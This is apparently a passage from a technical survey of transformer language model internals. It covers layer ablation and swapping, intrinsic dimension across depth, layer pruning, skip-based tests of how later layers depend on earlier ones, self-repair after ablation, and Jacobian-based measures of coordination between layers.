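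Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped adjacent layers in four GPT-2 models (2019) and four Pythia models (2023). The models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy in predicting the next token. This range can't include the first layer, because deleting or moving it made every model assign nearly equal probabilities to all tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one.

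Averages like these can hide a model's complete dependence on a layer for some tokens. Suppose a layer is essential for predicting 5% of tokens, such as those that complete a repeated name, and does nothing for the others. Deleting it would still leave 95% of predictions intact, which is the top of the reported range.

To explain why sensitivity varies with depth, Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages:

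- **Detokenisation.** Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers concentrates on nearby positions, and one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B links the pieces of words such as "refurbishments".
- **Feature engineering.** The next layers work out properties that depend on context. A probe that tells whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences is most accurate around the middle of the network, where the logit lens still shows no confident prediction.
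- **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, many neurons together turn these properties into candidates for the next token. The neurons that raise the scores of a small group of tokens are most common at about 85% of the depth.
- **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them, and the predictions become more confident.

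Lad and colleagues found these signs in 16 models, including newer ones from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. For the third stage, they also trained probes to predict from a few neurons whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons predicted this better than probes on any single neuron, and occasionally better than the model itself.

The swaps show that layers can be robust for different reasons. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues compared each MLP's output before and after moving it. In the second stage, when an MLP ran one place early, its output was closer to that of the layer it displaced than to its own normal output. Neighbouring layers in this stage seem able to substitute for each other, as iterative refinement predicts. In the third stage, a moved MLP's output changed little and stayed nearly at right angles to its neighbours' outputs. These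 MLPs seem to be specialised, and to tolerate a swap because they depend little on each other.

Repeating layers can help if the repeats don't replace other layers. Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks in the second half of the network made predictions more confident, and repeating those at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved scores on standard tests. Sun and colleagues saw no such gain when they repeated layers in Llama 2.

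The stages describe average behavior. Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. Knowing that layer 10 belongs to the "feature engineering" stage therefore narrows down what it might write but doesn't identify the features.

### Conversion at the two ends

Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which converts tokens into the format that the rest of the network uses. The 2026 study of transformers for tables by Balef and colleagues allows a check of this view, because its six models prepare their inputs in different ways. Skipping the first layer usually did the most damage, but it did less damage to TabICL and LimiX-2M, which process the data more thoroughly before the first layer. This is consistent with the first layer being sensitive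 because it converts the input, not because it comes first.

The last layer may similarly matter more when a model has more possible outputs. It mattered little when the tabular models sorted items into a few classes, but it became important when the TabPFN models predicted numbers by choosing among up to 5,000 ranges. Language models choose from a vocabulary that is larger still.

Balef and colleagues also trained a separate decoder for every layer. These decoders predicted well from early layers, while the model's own decoder often worked only on later ones. The early states already contained most of the answer, but in a format the final decoder couldn't decode. Most later layers could be skipped safely, partly because the remaining layers compensated. Swapping two layers was therefore often worse than skipping one, the reverse of what Lad and colleagues found in language models. Balef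 and colleagues suggest this is because some layers have adapted closely to their neighbours, or because disturbing two layers at once makes recovery harder.

### A rise and fall in dimensionality

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) also found evidence for stages, but they left every layer in place. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, they measured the *intrinsic dimension* of the states after each layer, which is roughly the number of independent ways the states vary. For example, a sheet of paper crumpled into a ball occupies three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of two.

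The method relies on distances between neighbouring points. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ. To find twice as many neighbours, one therefore has to go further by a factor of:

2^(1/d)

This is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.035 in twenty, so the ratio of the distances reveals d.

Cheng and colleagues applied this to five models with 32 layers and states of 4,096 numbers, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used the last state of many 20-token passages and found an intrinsic dimension only in the tens. In four of the models, it rose from about layer 6 or 7 to a peak and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT 6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to 23. Shuffling the words kept the dimension low throughout, and an untrained model had no peak.

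The content changed at the same depths. Probes for the length of the passage became less accurate as the dimension rose, while probes for grammar and meaning reached or approached their best accuracy within the peak and stayed at that level afterwards. Models in which the peak began earlier also tended to predict text better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between a later start and worse prediction), although with only five models the correlation could have other causes.

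Cheng and colleagues conclude that processing goes through a phase transition instead of a gradual refinement. They think refinement may still describe the layers after the peak in intrinsic dimension, much as Jastrzębski and colleagues proposed for image networks. The peak overlaps with the feature-engineering stage and independently supports a change of function there. But it doesn't show a change of format, because rotating all the states at one layer would leave their intrinsic dimension the same.

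### Removing layers for good

If some layers contribute little, engineers can delete them to make a model cheaper to run, which is known as layer pruning. Men, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ShortGPT*, a study first released in 2024, choose the layers that turn the state least. They score each layer as:

1 − cos(state before, state after)

Removing the 10 lowest-scoring of Llama 2 13B's 40 layers without retraining the model lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 55.0% to 54.7%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 28.9% to 2.4%.

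Men and colleagues also examined why the last layer is so important. Removing it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Removing only its MLP raised it to 12.4, while removing only its attention had little effect. They think this MLP acts as part of the decoder, which fits the idea that a conversion happens at the end.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of neighbouring layers and then briefly fine-tuned the models. Llama 2 models kept most of their MMLU score until about half of their layers were gone, and then the score fell abruptly to chance level. This happened at about 35% of layers removed for Mistral 7B and 20% for Qwen models. But the error in predicting ordinary text rose steadily with every layer removed, so the missing layers had been doing something that MMLU doesn't measure.

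When Gromov and colleagues removed the block of layers whose input and output were most alike, fine-tuning helped only modestly. When they instead removed the deepest layers except the last, Llama 2 70B did badly at first, but a little fine-tuning brought it level with the first method. They infer that fine-tuning repairs the connection between the remaining layers and adds no new knowledge. The last layer therefore seems to need input in a slightly different format from the one the middle layers produce, and a small correction is enough to convert it.

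Newer models show part of the same pattern. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) searched for good routes through a model, skipping some layers and repeating others. The routes almost never skipped the earliest layers. The skipped layers were mainly in a narrow middle band in smaller models and more spread out in larger ones. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many attention heads in the deeper layers of models such as Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B mostly attend to the marker at the start of the text, and that removing these heads has almost no effect.

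*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports a clear exception. It removed single layers from two models trained for the study, one of them with the usual pre-norm design. From the second layer onward, removing a deeper layer did more damage. Which layers are dispensable seems to depend on how a model was trained as well as on its architecture.

### Why mathematics fails first

Pruned models may fail at mathematics because it needs more steps within each pass, or because the answers are longer and small errors build up. Men and colleagues favour the second explanation. In a variant of their method, the tokens of the question skip the 10 layers but every token of the answer goes through all 40. The GSM8K score then recovered to 26.9%, close to the original, so the model could do without those layers while reading the problem but not while writing the solution.

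Gromov and colleagues have evidence for the first. They had a pruned Llama 2 70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and its score held up to pruning about as well as when it answered directly, while its GSM8K score fell as soon as they began removing layers. Its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, also fell immediately, although the test requires no long answer. However, the intact model scored only about 43% on MMLU when it wrote out its reasoning, against 69% when it answered directly, so the written steps may not have contributed much.

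Both explanations could be right, and answer length alone can have a large effect. If pruning adds a 0.1% chance per token of an error that the model never corrects, a 100-token answer has no such errors about 90% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer has none less than 1% of the time.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning. Qwen3-8B lost MMLU accuracy only gradually as they removed layers, but its score on a mathematics competition was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. More thinking tokens still generally improved its results with one layer missing, but hardly helped with two or three missing. Removing one layer was enough to badly affect a smaller model, s1.1-7B. On one competition problem, it correctly found the prime number 17, then kept repeating the same line about divisibility.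 Fine-tuning the pruned models on up to 10,000 worked examples recovered some accuracy, but they still fell further behind the intact models as the reasoning got longer.

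## Measuring how far later layers depend on earlier ones

To measure how far later layers depend on an earlier one, a researcher can skip the earlier layer and record how much the update of every later layer changes. If a later layer still writes nearly the same vector, the researcher can explain its update without referring to the skipped layer. This test is more direct than measuring the drop in accuracy after removing a layer, which doesn't show which of the remaining layers needed it. Two layers could both be essential to an answer without either using the other's output.

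### Skipping a layer and measuring later updates

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, mostly using ten GSM8K problems. They ran each problem normally, then again with layer s skipped. If uₗ is the normal update of a later layer l, and u′ₗ is its update in the second run, the relative change is:

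‖uₗ − u′ₗ‖ / ‖uₗ‖

This is 0 if layer l writes the same vector either way and 1 if it writes nothing, as happened to layer B in the three-coordinate example when A was missing. Csordás, Manning and Potts took the highest value over all token positions and problems, because a model may need some layers only rarely.

Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed many later updates, so these layers seem to build on one another. Skipping one in the second half had a much weaker effect on the layers after it, but changed the model's output probabilities about as much. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second-half layers are important for the current prediction and work mostly independently of one another.

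In another version, they skipped the layer only up to a certain token and measured the change only at later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few layers near the top. Some decline is unavoidable, because only attention in a later layer can carry what a layer writes to another position. Layer 70 has ten layers after it that can do this, and layer 80 has none. But this doesn't explain why the effect is already so weak just past the middle, where nearly half the layers remain.

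Other measurements changed at about the same depth. The length of the updates relative to the state was fairly constant in the first half, fell sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The cosine between each update and the state it was added to was near zero at first, then mostly positive, then negative until near the middle, where it became positive again. Csordás and colleagues interpret a cosine of zero as writing a new feature, a negative one as erasing existing features and a positive one as strengthening them. They warn that superposition may undermine this interpretation and that a layer can do several of these things at once. For example, if the state points along (1, 0) and the update is (−1, 3), the cosine is about −0.32, which looks like erasure even though most of the update points in a new direction.

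The shorter updates in the second half also make the skipping test harder to interpret, because the formula doesn't adjust for the size of the skipped update. Suppose layer 20 writes a vector 20% as long as the state and layer 60 writes one 5% as long. Even if later layers were equally sensitive to both, skipping layer 20 would have about four times the effect of skipping layer 60. Weak dependence on late layers could therefore mean that they write little, that the layers after them respond weakly to what they write, or both.

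A skipped layer can also affect a later one through the layers in between. To isolate direct links, Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's update from the input of a later layer, without letting the resulting change spread further. A few pairs of layers had notably strong links, and some of these pairs were far apart. When the researchers looked only at effects on later tokens, these links resembled those that induction heads would produce. A layer may therefore depend heavily on only a few of the layers before it.

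### Harder problems do not use more layers

If a model solves a problem in steps within a single pass, problems with more steps should rely more on later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score:

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here eₗ is the average effect of skipping layer l on later layers at later tokens. If only layers 10 and 20 matter, and matter equally, the score is 15. If layer 20 matters three times as much as layer 10, the score is 17.5. The score did not rise with the number of steps in questions from MQuAKE, a set of multi-step factual questions, or with the difficulty of problems from MATH, a harder mathematics dataset. The test used 20 examples for each level.

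Csordás and colleagues also replaced the state of one token at a time with an uninformative average, to find how deep into the network the model still needed that token. On an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, with no sign that the model left later steps for later layers. A two-step factual question gave a less clear result. The researchers take these results as evidence that the models don't combine intermediate results. The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a model could finish two or three steps within the first 40 layers and use the rest to refine the answer. The results do suggest that extra steps don't push the computation deeper.

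Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found the same in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models used about the same share of their layers for common-sense questions as for competition mathematics. Versions trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more of their depth either, so their advantage probably comes from writing out more steps.

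The architecture doesn't require this pattern. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation did use later layers, especially in a design that reuses the same weights at every depth. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same kind of problem made little difference.

The split between halves was weaker in Qwen 3 models than in Llama, and Qwen 3 32B was an exception. Its early layers seemed to gather information without using each other's results from earlier tokens. From around layer 40 of 64, the model began to combine this information, with much of the combining done in a single layer. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the skipping test to seven families of models trained on proteins. Late layers generally had weak effects on later computation in these models too, but in the ESM3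 family the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers.

Csordás and colleagues used small samples and describe their work as a case study of Llama and Qwen models. Because they report maximum values, more examples could only raise them. The late layers, which they found to be weakly linked, may therefore depend on each other more strongly when the input is unusual. The researchers also leave open how models solve harder problems without using more depth.

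### When later layers make up for a missing one

Most ablation studies measure only the model's output, which can hide changes in later layers that offset the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found such changes in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top token, as in direct logit attribution. The total effect is the change in that logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

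For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer's output was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because the removal can also disrupt later layers that use the output. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 caused attention in layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, such responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the size of the removed direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the response. Attention layers not involved in the compensation barely changed.

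Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair across several model families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. In some cases it was larger than the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

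Part of this comes from normalisation and involves no response from any later layer. Removing a head often makes the final state shorter, so the model divides everything else by a smaller number. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after removal, the logit changes by:

(S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough figure, that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Much of the remaining repair came from a small number of MLP neurons that normally write in the opposite direction to the head's output, and do so less when the head's output is removed.

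Later studies found a smaller role for normalisation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a 2026 paper on finding backup components, known backups kept about 80% of their increased importance when the normalisation was held fixed. The backups appeared when the matching set of heads was removed, but not when removing other sets of three heads did similar damage. This suggests that the backups respond to the loss of a particular signal, not to damage in general.

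### A response that was there all along

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the later components said to "repair" an ablation were already responding to the signal, rather than starting to respond only after its removal. The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite kind. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of this signal, λ, instead of deleting it. At λ = 1 the neurons had their normal values, at −1 their values for the opposite statement, and at 0 values halfway between.

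If later components stepped in only after a loss, their contribution would stay level and then jump. It followed an approximately straight line instead:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is how much a later component supports the correct verdict, "own" is the part of E that doesn't depend on the varied signal, and γ is the component's response to that signal. With own = 1 and γ = −3, the component opposes the correct verdict by 2 in a normal run but supports it by 1 when λ is 0. A researcher who saw only these two runs might wrongly think the component's rule had changed.

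Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, 52 of them in the opposing direction. Components also tended to respond more strongly when their input weights aligned with what the main neurons write. This is close to the idea behind virtual weights, so some self-repair may be predictable without removing anything. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked. However, they studied a single task with a one-word answer, and chose components whose output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth.

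### Why ablation can misjudge a component

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, show that the size of a model can determine how important a component looks. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Several heads retrieve this name, and others suppress whichever name the model is about to predict. The harm to the output, H, is:

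H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution lost with the retrieval heads, R is the reduction in suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. When ten retrieval heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, reduced suppression restored 0.32 logits of the loss, other components 0.51 and normalisation 0.14, for a total of 0.97.

They then compared Pythia models at the same direct loss of 0.5 logits. Pythia-410M restored about 0.55 logits, so it favoured the correct name slightly more than before. Pythia-12B restored only about 0.12, leaving a net loss of about 0.38. Judging by the output alone, the heads would seem useless in the small model and important in the large one, even though the researchers had removed the same direct contribution from both.

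Rushing and Nanda point out that ablation also creates internal states that may never arise from real text. They recommend replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt instead of zeros, or holding the normalisation fixed. They are less worried about studies that only need to find the most important components, because those components often stand out even after partial self-repair. They also observed informally that self-repair doesn't seem to compensate for ablating induction heads or heads that copy the previous token.

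Self-repair means that a model can keep working without a layer that normally matters, so the mild damage from deleting middle layers doesn't show that they are unimportant. Self-repair is also a form of dependence, because later layers change what they write when an earlier one is removed. Many of the affected layers in Chinchilla 7B were in the second half, where Csordás and colleagues found little dependence in other models.

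The difference may come from how dependence is measured. Suppose a late layer's update is (10, −1), where the second number is its effect on the top token's score. If removing an earlier layer changes the update to (10, 0), the whole vector changes by only about 10%. But the late layer no longer lowers the top token's score, which could change the answer. A late layer's update can therefore depend little on earlier layers overall but heavily in the few directions that decide the next token.

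### Do neighbouring layers use the same directions?

Skipping a layer is a large change, whereas a Jacobian measures the response to a tiny one. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, write the Jacobian of each layer as:

J = I + R

Here I again represents the skip path, and the remainder R measures how the layer's own update responds to a small change in its input. If R were zero, the layer would write the same vector after any such change.

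They used a singular value decomposition to find the 64 input directions to which each layer responds most strongly, and the 64 output directions in which those responses appear. If the columns of Uₗ are the output directions of one layer, and the columns of Vₗ₊₁ are the input directions of the next, their alignment is:

‖UₗᵀVₗ₊₁‖² / 64

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of the product. Alignment is 1 if the first layer responds only in directions that the next layer reads most strongly. If the directions are random in a state of 4,096 numbers, alignment is about 0.016.

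In Llama 3.1 8B, the average alignment between the remainders of neighbouring layers was 0.019, barely above chance. An untrained OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was at chance level. The fully trained version averaged 0.060, with values of 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. Training evidently created some coordination between the middle layers, but the values were still far below 1. Fernando and Guitchounts don't know whether this exception comes from OLMo's design or its training.

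These results support the idea of a shared space in which most neighbouring layers don't form a close chain, but they can't rule out other kinds of dependence. The method compares only neighbouring layers, whereas the pairs that stood out in Llama were sometimes far apart. It also passes each state through a layer as if the text had just one token, so it can't detect a head that reads from an earlier position. It would also miss any information passed between layers along directions outside the strongest 64.

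*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) seems to disagree, though both findings can be true. It also leaves out the skip path, but it measures whether the singular vectors of different layers' Jacobians line up. According to Fernando and Guitchounts, it found alignment across layers in more than 30 models, and better-performing models tended to have more of it. Two layers that both read a country and write its capital use the same input directions and the same output directions, but neither reads what the other writes. Such layers would do similar work side by side, much as in the averaging explanation that Liu and colleagues proposed for Pythia.

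The similarity of successive states is a poor substitute for either test. In *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), an earlier study of Llama 3.1 8B by the same two researchers, most individual coordinates were strongly correlated from one layer to the next. The skip path would produce much of this correlation even if no layer used another's output.

### Splitting an update into a tokenwise part and a remainder

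Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, asks how much of a layer's update an observer could predict from one token's own state, without the earlier tokens that attention reads:

new state = T(old state) + r

T is a simple map that takes one token at a time, and r is whatever T doesn't predict. For each state, Yoo found 64 similar states from other texts and fitted a linear map from their old values to their new ones. T therefore varies from state to state, but it doesn't use the other tokens in the text.

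The update predicted by T pointed in almost the same direction as the real update, while the remainder often pointed more than 60 degrees away from the real update. Yoo then replaced the real new state with T's prediction and ran the rest of the model. Larger remainders generally went with larger changes in the model's output, with a rank correlation between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo concludes that most of an update is routine and that the computation important to the output is concentrated in the remainder.

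The second claim needs a stronger test. Replacing the new state with T's prediction removes exactly the remainder r, so a larger remainder means a larger edit, which usually has a larger effect. Showing that the remainder is especially important requires comparing its removal with other changes of the same size.

The remainder can include anything too complicated for T, not only the contribution of other tokens. Yoo found a similar split in Mamba, a type of model without attention. In the main results, T could use at most 64 independent directions, so it may have failed to copy parts of the old state that the skip path preserves. All the models were small, with at most 1.4 billion parameters. The method may still help researchers find layers whose updates they could mostly explain from one token's state, and tokens where that explanation is likely to fail.

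### Weak dependence and readable content

The skipping results seem hard to reconcile with the lens evidence. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed persistent content well into the second half of the network, and removing its strongest directions nearly eliminated two-step reasoning. If layers in the second half of a network mostly refine the current prediction, it isn't clear why they would need intermediate results.

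Much of the conflict disappears once we distinguish content from the layers that wrote it. A word written at 40% of the depth can stay readable until 90% because the skip path preserves it, even if no layer in between adds to it. A late layer that uses this word depends on the first half of the network, where Csordás and colleagues found strong effects. Their results show only that late layers make little use of what other late layers write.

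"Second half" is also a loose description, because the depth of the change depends on the measure. In Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, Hu and colleagues found that updates began to reinforce the state at 73% of the depth. The logit lens's prediction came reasonably close to the final one only at 91%, where the KL divergence between them fell below half its maximum. Between those depths, the model is adding to existing content, but its prediction has not yet settled. The measures are not very stable, however. In one small model, the KL divergence fell below half its maximum at 7% of the depth on GSM8K, but at 75% and 89% on two other tasks.

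The Jacobian lens's directions make up only a small part of the state, so late layers could respond strongly to them while the layers' overall updates hardly changed.

Differences between tasks and models may explain some of the remaining discrepancy. Models usually write out their working on GSM8K problems, so they have less need to keep an unwritten result in the residual stream than on the two-step questions used to test the lens. The main lens results also come from Claude, while the main skipping results come from Llama. Qwen 3 32B shows that even models of similar design can use their depth differently.

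The Jacobian lens detects information that a token holds for later tokens, but in Llama, what the second half of the layers writes at one token barely affects the tokens after it. This may be because the lens detects content from the first half that late attention heads still use, or because late layers in Claude write more information for later tokens than those in Llama do. The removal experiment on Claude covered a wide range of layers at once, so it can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers could test them by skipping one late layer at a time, only at the tokens before the answer, on two-step questions and checking whether the intermediate word and the answer change.
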